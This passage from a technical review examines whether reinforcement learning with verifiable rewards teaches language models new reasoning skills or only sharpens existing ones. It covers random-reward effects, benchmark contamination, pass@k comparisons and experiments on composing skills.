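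Shao and colleagues then changed the habit directly by making the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of five of the six models they tried from outside the Qwen2.5-Math series. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which rose from 3% to 13%. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any response that contained the word "python" raised its score at least as much as the prompt did.

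Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from any solution that contained Python. The format reward then stopped helping, which is what we'd expect if its benefit came from code. The incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, though less well on harder tests, so code can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the training may also have encouraged other useful behavior, such as less repetition.

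Correct rewards still improved the model when solutions with code earned no reward. With correct rewards and no such restriction, the model used more code at first and then less, while its solutions in ordinary language became more accurate. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. The other rewards changed the score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, whereas random and incorrect rewards had each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024.

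### How a random reward can change a model

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a random reward pushes a correct solution down as often as it pushes it up, and the average advantage is zero. Even if most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, that doesn't explain why random rewards work.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on how far an update can move a token's probability. Once a probability has passed the limit, clipping cancels any push that would take it further away but allows a push that brings it back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example in which the limit is 20% in either direction:

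| Starting probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Average effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 102% | Upward |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | Close to zero |

A token that starts at 85% probability can fall below the lower clipping limit of 68%, and clipping then favors updates that raise it again. Its probability can never pass the upper limit of 102%, so clipping never favors updates that lower it. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely, regardless of their content. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these apparently include the tokens that begin a Python program.

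Without clipping, runs with random rewards no longer improved reliably, and some got better or worse by chance, which supports this account. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, but a later version gives clipping as the main explanation.

However, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, cites a study which found that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal, and that stronger models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. The review describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

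*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters. An OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a math problem. Results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction was included, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On this account, the instruction prompts useful behavior even without a real problem, and some of the random updates reinforce that behavior. The effect would then not be limited to Qwen's tendency to use Python.

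### Memorized test questions

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains on MATH-500 arose because Qwen2.5 had seen the test during pre-training. They gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue.

| Test | Model | Rest of the question reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
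| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0% | 2% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Llama3.1-8B | 0% | 1% |

Completing more than half of the questions word for word is hard to explain without memorization, especially as the model could not do the same on a newer test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 6 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions exactly, but none from AIME 2025. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 21.2% of the MATH-500 questions. Memorization matters beyond the experiments with random rewards because much of the evidence for zero RL comes from Qwen2.5 models and these same tests. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination from the close similarity between MATH's training and validation questions.

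Memorization alone would raise a model's score both before and after training, so it wouldn't necessarily produce a gain. Wu and colleagues argue that the prompt format explains the difference. Qwen's official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations, substantially reduced the base model's accuracy, so much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model had achieved without the template.

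To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, involving whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. For 5-step and 10-step problems separately, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Because the model rarely matched a long decimal exactly, they gave partial reward for answers that came close. Training with accurate rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable improvement, and performance collapsed under inverted rewards, where better answers earned less.

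Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out general mathematical strength as the reason for the earlier gains and points to contamination. The claim that it rules out mathematical strength seems too strong, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. If a random reward works by making a good habit more frequent, it can help only on problems where the model has a good habit that it underuses, and there may be no such habit for long chains of additions and divisions.

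Memorized answers also don't explain everything Shao and colleagues observed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they replaced the numbers in familiar questions, so it wasn't just reciting answers. But when they rewrote the questions with a different story, it stopped writing code. They suspect the model had read many solutions that used code this way. It may have memorized types of problem and a method for each, which is something between recalling an answer and reasoning about a new question.

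A higher score on MATH-500 isn't enough to show that a Qwen2.5 model has learned from its reward, because even an irrelevant prompt can raise the score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same researchers, one such prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat the model before reinforcement learning when its prompt includes a few worked examples, since this requires no further training. Two other useful checks are a training run with random rewards and a test released after the model.

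These findings don't justify dismissing R1-Zero. Shao et al. and Wu et al. used much smaller models, and Shao et al.'s main runs lasted 300 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also tested R1 on AIME 2025 questions that appeared after its training. R1 solved 75% of them, close to its 79.8% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base, solved 22% of the 2025 questions. Memorized questions can't account for that difference. However, R1 had also had supervised fine-tuning, so this isn't a direct test of zero RL.

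### Reasoning without reinforcement learning

If a base model already contains the reasoning, it should be possible to elicit it without reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du tried to do this without changing the model's parameters. They repeatedly resampled text from a base model, guided by the probability the model gave to each text. According to Bangera and Gupta's *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), this matched the performance that other researchers had reached with RLVR.

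This is a more direct challenge to the idea that rewards teach new reasoning, because the method uses no rewards and no training. The result suggests that, on the problems tested, good solutions were already among the base model's high-probability texts, but ordinary sampling often missed them. It doesn't cover solutions to which the base model gives almost no probability. Matching scores also don't prove that the two methods work the same way, and resampling needs extra computation for every answer, whereas a trained model has had most of that computation done in advance.

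In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues studied models' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which break it into recurring patterns, and steering vectors, which researchers add to it to change what a model does. According to Bangera and Gupta's summary, the patterns associated with reasoning already existed in the base model, and later training taught the model when to use them.

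The distinction between "how" and "when" may be less clear than the title implies. A student who can check a calculation but never notices when one needs checking is not yet good at mathematics. If post-training teaches a model when to use a skill, it may be teaching an important part of that skill. The study also compared only a base model and a finished one, so it couldn't show how the change developed.

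Bangera and Gupta instead followed a model through training. They examined 13 checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, from step 200 to step 2,600 of RLVR, using grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They took the model's correct solutions, inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as adding 3 to a number, and let the model continue. They then trained probes (simple classifiers) to detect the mistake from the model's internal activity.

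For that kind of mistake, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The variation was smaller than the margin of error, and results for two other kinds of mistake were similarly flat. To check that the method could detect change, the researchers trained another probe to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's final output but not its internal representation of arithmetic mistakes.

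Their broader claim, that the model's ability "was already there", goes further than the experiment supports. The earliest checkpoint had already had 200 steps of RLVR, and the model had been trained to follow instructions before that, so they never measured a base model or even the model just before reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the period they studied, which leaves little improvement to explain. With 256 attempts per problem, the share solved at least once rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three of the 128 problems sampled.

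The flat probe scores are also ambiguous. In a larger follow-up run, the probes averaged 0.98 at their best layer, so the scores could barely have risen even if the model had come to represent mistakes more clearly. A probe can also show only that information about a mistake is present in the model's activity. The model might learn to use that information better during training without any change in the probe's score.

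## Does reinforcement learning solve problems the base model cannot?

To test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, researchers give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and compare how many problems each solves at least once. In many of these tests, the trained model solves more problems on the first attempt, but the base model catches up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then solves more.

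### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to sample k answers to each problem and check whether any is correct, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a steadier estimator from research on code generation. For each problem they sampled n answers, where n is at least k, and counted the number c that were correct. Then:

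pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, C(14, 4) / C(16, 4) is 1,001 / 1,820, or 0.55, so pass@4 is 0.45. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the right value on average. Putting the observed success rate of 2/16 into 1 − (1 − p)^4 would give 0.41, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

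The curves of two models can cross because the final score is an average over all problems in the test. Suppose a test has only two problems. The base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
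| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets seven attempts. Training could have this effect without penalizing a correct solution to B. With 16 rollouts per question, about 72% of the base model's groups for B would contain no correct answer, so the model would learn nothing from them. Meanwhile, the updates from A change parameters that B also depends on.

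### Evidence that base models solve more

Yue and colleagues compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and image-based problems before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the versions that the *SimpleRL-Zoo* researchers had trained by zero RL. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and each wrote up to 1,024 answers per question.

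The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested Yu and colleagues' DAPO model and the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Liu and colleagues trained. Reinforcement learning had given these models a lead of nearly 30 points over their base models on AIME 2024, but the base models still overtook them as k grew.

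On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model solved one problem that the starting model had not, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

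Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit the answer to about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. They counted the problems for which at least one trace was sound:

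| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without easily guessed questions | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

(The researchers excluded a seventh AIME problem that the base model had solved, because the model's trace skipped steps and they couldn't judge it.) Most of the base models' rare successes on these problems were therefore real solutions, although the AIME sample is very small.

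In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition questions and tracked its scores on those questions and on 821 others from the same collection.

| | Pass@1, training questions | Pass@256, training questions | Pass@1, new questions | Pass@256, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
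| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On new questions, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. The later steps thus mostly fit the model to its 2,000 training questions, and some of the lost coverage may come from overfitting to a small dataset.

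The base model still led at large k when Yue and colleagues changed the set-up. Training with 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k at large k, but it stayed below the base model's. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's output less varied, so they sampled the trained model more randomly until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but its pass@k at large k was still lower.

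### Weak points in the argument

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and is limited by it, and that base models consistently score higher at large k. Their own results include exceptions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, and all six versions beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, scoring between 96.4% and 97.4% against its 96.2%. The largest of these gaps is only six questions, and the GRPO model lost its lead by step 300. But the base model's advantage depends on the test and on when training stops, so it is not a fixed limit.

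The claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning paths rests partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token))

The sum runs over the T tokens of the text, and a lower value means that the text is more predictable to the model. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random, took 16 responses to each from the trained model, and found that the base model gave them low perplexity, similar to that of the responses it was most likely to generate. Two problems are too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a single decisive step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never generate it.

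The two programming experiments started from models that had already had supervised fine-tuning, because zero RL was unstable and less effective on these tasks. One used an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model and the other a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the mathematics experiments, they therefore don't compare an RLVR-trained model with its base model.

Another objection is that success at large k is often of little practical use. If a model finds the right answer once in 1,024 attempts, someone has to pick it out from 1,023 wrong ones. Taking the most common answer won't work, and outside a test there is no answer key. When a program has good unit tests, they can identify a correct attempt automatically, so high coverage is directly useful. For most other work, a trained model that succeeds in 90% of attempts is far better than a base model that succeeds in 30%, whatever their pass@256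 scores. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use pass@k only to study the limits of what a model can do.

### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky answers distort the comparison more than Yue and colleagues' hand checks suggest. In one of their examples, a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, confused two points, and still got the correct answer, 480.

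They therefore defined CoT-pass@k, which uses the same estimator but counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. Checking every trace by hand would have been too much work, so they had a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one three times. They reported results for traces that passed at least one, at least two, or all three checks, and inspected some of the disputed cases themselves.

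Wen and colleagues found, as earlier work had, that Qwen2.5-32B overtakes the DAPO model trained from it at large k when both are scored by ordinary pass@k. With CoT-pass@k, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 questions, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition, the two models differed little at large k, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to DAPO's training data, which contained only mathematics questions with whole-number answers.

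This is good evidence that pass@k on AIME overstates how well base models reason. The estimated size of the overstatement depends on the judge. Its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so it could reject a short but valid solution, and base models tend to write shorter solutions than models trained with reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues name their reliance on a language model as the judge as a key limitation.

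They also prove a theorem about why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. If a sound trace leads to a correct answer with probability α, and a flawed one with a lower probability β, then with many rollouts per question GRPO gives sound traces a positive advantage on average and flawed traces a negative one. For example, if 20% of traces are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the average advantages are about +1.46 and −0.36. Flawed traces that reach the right answer are still rewarded, but not often enough to make flawed reasoning more common.

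The theorem explains how GRPO can make a model more likely to reason well, but if none of the model's rollouts on a question is sound, GRPO has no sound reasoning there to strengthen. In that respect, the theorem is consistent with both Yue and colleagues' account and Wen and colleagues' own.

For programming, Wen and colleagues report gains in ordinary pass@k up to k = 1,024 on most versions of LiveCodeBench, with the gains coming from medium and hard problems. A program is unlikely to pass every unit test by luck, so these results don't need a judge to rule out lucky answers. However, both trained models in this comparison started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In mathematics, a model trained from the same distilled model showed no clear advantage at large k, even when only answers with sound reasoning counted.

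### Longer training and less familiar tasks

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues instead that the curves crossed because earlier experiments trained models too briefly and on too narrow a range of tasks. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and on more varied problems. They report that on some tasks the starting model failed no matter how many answers they sampled, while the trained model succeeded every time. According to Wen and colleagues, the *ProRL* researchers also acknowledged that coverage, as measured by pass@k, had shrunk.

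*ProRL* again started from a distilled model, so it does not test zero RL, but it does contradict the general claim that RLVR never takes a model beyond its starting point. The kind of task seems to matter. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the pass@k curves of a 7-billion-parameter model and its base model crossed on AIME. But reinforcement learning increased coverage at both 7 and 32 billion parameters on Zebra Puzzles, in which the solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues. The researchers suggest that such puzzles are rarer in pre-training data than mathematics and code, so the base model has more left to learn. They also found that pass@k is sensitive to the sampling settings and advise interpreting it cautiously.

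*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) is a test for new ability in ordinary high-school mathematics. Most existing tests are unsuitable because base models already solve nearly every problem in them within 1,024 attempts. The researchers began with 53,682 problems, kept those with clear whole-number answers, and removed any that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved in 16 attempts. From a sample of the rest, they kept problems for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini reproduced the reference answer, to guard against errors in the answer key. After checking for overlap with common tests, they had 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters each attempt every problem 1,024 times. The final set has 181 problems that at least one model failed to solve.

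For each trained model, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted only the problems that its starting model had failed. They define the expansion rate as the share of these problems that the trained model solves within 1,024 attempts.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Problems its starting model failed | Newly solved | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 115 | 6 | 5.2% |
| *ProRL* model, version 1 | 115 | 9 | 7.8% |
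| *ProRL* model, version 2 | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 99 | 21 | 21.2% |

The second *ProRL* version had more training than the first and solved two more problems. Skywork-OR1 did much better, and its training included measures to keep its output varied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that this allowed more exploration, but the model was also larger and the comparison doesn't separate the two. (Models distilled from a stronger teacher had expansion rates of about 60%.)

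Even the small expansion rates may be too high. If the starting model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, which labels the problem "unsolved". A fresh batch of 1,024 attempts from the same model, with no further training, would then have a 40% chance of solving it. The expansion rates set the starting model's score to zero by definition, so chance successes like this are counted as progress. Repeating the test with new samples from the starting models would show how large the effect is.

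*MATH-Beyond* and *ProRL* don't directly contradict each other, because a model can learn to solve a type of puzzle it has rarely seen and still make little progress on competition mathematics, which makes up much of its training data.

### Solutions the model no longer starts

A falling pass@k could mean that a model has forgotten how to carry out some solutions, or that it can still carry them out but no longer tries. Zhou and Li (2026) separated these possibilities in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a game in which the player has to reach a target using each given number once, for example making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9. A program can list every solution, so they knew exactly which ones a model had missed.

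They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 new problems at several points.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage, measured by pass@256, ended well above the base model's level but well below its peak at step 50, so whether it rose or fell depends on the starting point. Less than 3% of the base model's output was in a valid format, so part of the early rise probably came from learning to format answers.

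To find out what happened to the lost solutions, Zhou and Li looked at openings that the model rarely chose. They supplied the first number and operation, as in "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model finish. This raised the share of attempts that reached a valid solution with that opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. An earlier version of the model reached only 11.3% with the same kind of help. So during training, the model became better at completing these solutions but much less likely to begin them.

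Pass@k cannot distinguish a model that never starts on a solution from one that could not finish it. Zhou and Li also recovered some of the lost variety without further training by blending some of the final model's later layers with those from step 50. This increased the share of solutions found by 37% and did not reduce pass@1.

Countdown is much simpler than competition mathematics. On longer problems, Zhou and Li again found that the models' first calculations became less varied, but difficulty carrying out the later steps also limited performance.

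### Is there a price for every gain?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, presents the crossing curves as a trade that follows from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In Liu's model, a language model has a fixed set of strategies and chooses among them with certain probabilities. Each strategy has some chance of solving each problem. Training changes how often the model chooses each strategy:

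new weight ∝ old weight × exp(τ × average success)

Here τ is the amount of training, and the average is over all problems. Since the weights must add up to 1, strategies that work on many problems gain weight as those that work on few lose it.

Suppose there are three problems. Strategy S always solves the first two and never the third, and strategy T solves only the third. The base model uses S 70% of the time and T 30%. S solves 2/3 of the problems and T solves 1/3, so reinforcement learning favors S.

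| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on S | 70% | 98% |
| Weight on T | 30% | 2% |
| Pass@1 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Pass@10 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Liu proves that if every strategy is the only one that can solve some problem, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. This alone doesn't make the curves cross, but they must cross if, in addition, the problems that the base model finds hardest can be solved only by strategies with below-average success, as with the third problem here. If these conditions fail, an update may raise pass@1 without lowering the success rate on any problem. For example, if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it.

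The theorem explains why training might make a model worse at some problems even though no reward encourages failure. This can happen because the problems share strategies, and making one strategy more likely makes others less likely. Liu shows that if each problem had its own weights, idealized training would never lower the success rate on any problem.

The paper's broader conclusion, that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves, is less secure. Liu's mathematical model assumes that training can't create or improve a strategy, so training can only redistribute attempts among strategies the base model already has. Zhou and Li's result suggests that this assumption is too strict, because their model's success with a given opening almost doubled during training. Liu makes no claim about any particular language model beyond what published curves show.

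### Gains hidden by forgetting

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models rely too much on the features they learned first, a tendency called primacy bias, so reinforcement learning mostly improves performance on problems they already handle well. On this account, a model can learn to solve new problems, but only if training pushes it further from its starting point, and it then forgets how to solve some of the easier ones.

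Nguyen and colleagues measured how much several published models had changed during training. They used each base model's outputs and gradients to predict the trained model's outputs with a linear approximation. The predictions were very close for models trained with reinforcement learning (divergence of at most 0.13) but failed for two models trained with supervised fine-tuning (12.7 and 17.9). Reinforcement learning had therefore changed the internal features of the models it trained very little. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, though, because the models also differed in their data and amount of training.

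The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on the full set of MATH questions, only the easy ones, or only the hard ones, and measured pass@128.

| Training questions | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on easy questions reduced coverage on all three tests. Training on hard questions roughly preserved it, with small gains on two tests and a small loss on Minerva. The gain on MATH-500 is about one question, so the results are better evidence that training on hard questions avoided most of the loss in coverage than that it increased coverage.

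When Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard questions to 2,048 steps, pass@128 fell overall but kept rising on the problems the starting model had never solved. The overall score fell because the model no longer solved some problems it used to solve, which hid the gains. As in *MATH-Beyond*, some of the apparent gain could be luck, because the researchers chose problems the starting model had failed. But the same selection applied to the model trained on all questions, which improved much less, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

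This account fits several of the conflicting results. In mathematics, a base model already solves most test problems given enough attempts, so training can add few new solutions but can make the model forget many old ones. On an unfamiliar puzzle, the model has little to forget, so new solutions raise the total. The account also suggests that it would be better to list the problems a model gained and lost separately, as Yue and colleagues' data allow, because a single pass@k score combines the two. The language-model experiments behind the account used one instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, so they don't show whether larger models also lose old solutions as they gain new ones.

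### What frontier models can tell us

The controlled experiments above mostly used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so results from the strongest models might seem more informative. If such a model solved a problem with no published solution, that would be stronger evidence of real problem-solving than a high score on an old competition, because the model couldn't simply have memorized the answer.

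A model's success on a set of problems wouldn't by itself show which part of its training made the difference. To credit reinforcement learning, researchers would need to give the base version of the model the same problems, tools and budget, with enough attempts to estimate how many it can solve at least once. Without that comparison, the success could reflect better pre-training, supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, or heavy computation while answering. Even if the base model failed every problem, researchers would still need saved copies of the model from before and after each training stage to separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of reinforcement learning.

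## When can reinforcement learning build a skill the base model lacks?

Answer checks give a model no training signal on a problem it fails in every rollout. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 1.6% chance (1 − 0.999^16) of containing a success.

Repeating questions helps very little when the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts. If DeepSeek drew its roughly 80,000 questions evenly, R1-Zero trained on each one about four times and made about 64 attempts at it. That would give it a 6% chance of solving such a problem at least once. It would need about 3,000 attempts at the same problem for a 95% chance.

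Progress on such a problem therefore has to carry over from easier ones that share some of its steps. Researchers use the term "composition" for combining known skills into a longer solution.

### Better steps or a new skill?

Suppose a solution takes five steps, the model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the errors are independent. The whole solution is then right 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of the time. Practice on single steps gives a far better training signal, because a group of 16 attempts at one step will almost always contain both successes and failures. As the steps improve, the whole solution improves much faster:

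| Success rate on each step | Success rate on all five | At least one success in 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 4% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 40% |
| 70% | 17% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% | nearly 100% |

It is hard to say whether a model that moves from the top row to the bottom one has gained a new skill. It could already perform every step, and training only made the steps more reliable, but it now solves a problem it almost never solved before.

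Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this a new capability. They treat a problem as beyond a model if the model solves it less than about 2.3% of the time, roughly the highest rate compatible with no successes in 128 attempts, and as within reach at 12.5%. By this standard, a model whose success rate on each step rises from 30% to 70% has acquired a capability.

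Whether a skill appears to be new depends on how many attempts researchers sample from the base model. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. So for the same change, researchers who sampled 128 attempts would probably report a new ability, while those who sampled 1,024, as Yue and colleagues did, would probably find that the base model already had it.

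Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four invented systems of calculation. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and the model adds movements along a line. "FWD (ad)" means 3 steps forward and "BACK (ef)" means 33 steps back, so the total is 30 steps back, or "BACK (ec)". The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO only on single operations, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

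After training, 22.6% of the problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts became solvable by the 12.5% standard, with an average success rate of about 60%. Bad luck in the original sampling can't explain a rise that large. Success on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. However, training made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered, while Qwen mostly avoided this.

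But an expression with five operations tells the model what to do and in what order, so the experiment shows that better steps help a model carry out a plan it has been given. In most mathematics problems, the model must also find the plan. Qu cites a study by Qin and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more dependable on problems they already knew how to solve, while weak planning limited them on less familiar ones.

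### Teaching f and g but not f(g(x))

A model that gets better at individual steps can't always combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that a model that has mastered two functions often can't apply one after the other, but that reinforcement learning can teach it to.

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If one function removes repeated letters and another appends the string in reverse, applying them in that order to "hello" gives "helo" and then "helooleh". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first wrote solutions to single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct solutions, removed the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on these examples so that it had to remember what each function did.

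Yuan and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on new problems that hid the function definitions, rewarding it only for the correct final string. They built these problems from some of the functions and kept the others for testing. One version of the model practiced single functions and another practiced pairs.

The version that practiced single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them. If it had applied each function just as accurately in combinations, it should have solved about 81% of problems with two functions and 73% of those with three. It solved fewer than 25% of the two-function problems and almost none of the three-function problems. The version that practiced pairs reached 64% on new pairs. Training with pairs also raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on those with four, though the model had practiced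 neither.

The models' mistakes explain the difference. When the version trained on single functions failed a problem with three functions, more than half the time it had ignored the combination, for example by analyzing only one function. After training on pairs, the model no longer made that mistake and failed mostly because it got an individual function wrong.

Sampling more answers widened the gap. On problems with five functions, a version trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points at pass@1 and by about 25 points at pass@1,024. Yue and colleagues had reported the opposite pattern, in which the base model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the base model could already solve those problems with enough attempts, so it could earn reward in training without learning much that was new.

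The skill also carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic game that Zhou and Li used. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on basic Countdown skills, and it solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on strings only, its accuracy rose to 35% if the training included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% if it didn't. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely. So the ability to combine skills can transfer, but the model still needs the basic skills the new task requires.

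This is good evidence that answer checks can teach composition, though it is less clear that the skill was new to Llama. The first stage fine-tuned the model for two epochs on about 116,000 solutions to single-function problems, which may have taught it to stop after applying one function. Reinforcement learning would then have restored a habit that an ordinary instruction-tuned model already has. The transfer to Countdown is consistent with either explanation.

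Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs. Like STaR, this method trains the model on its own correct solutions. It reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on problems with three functions.

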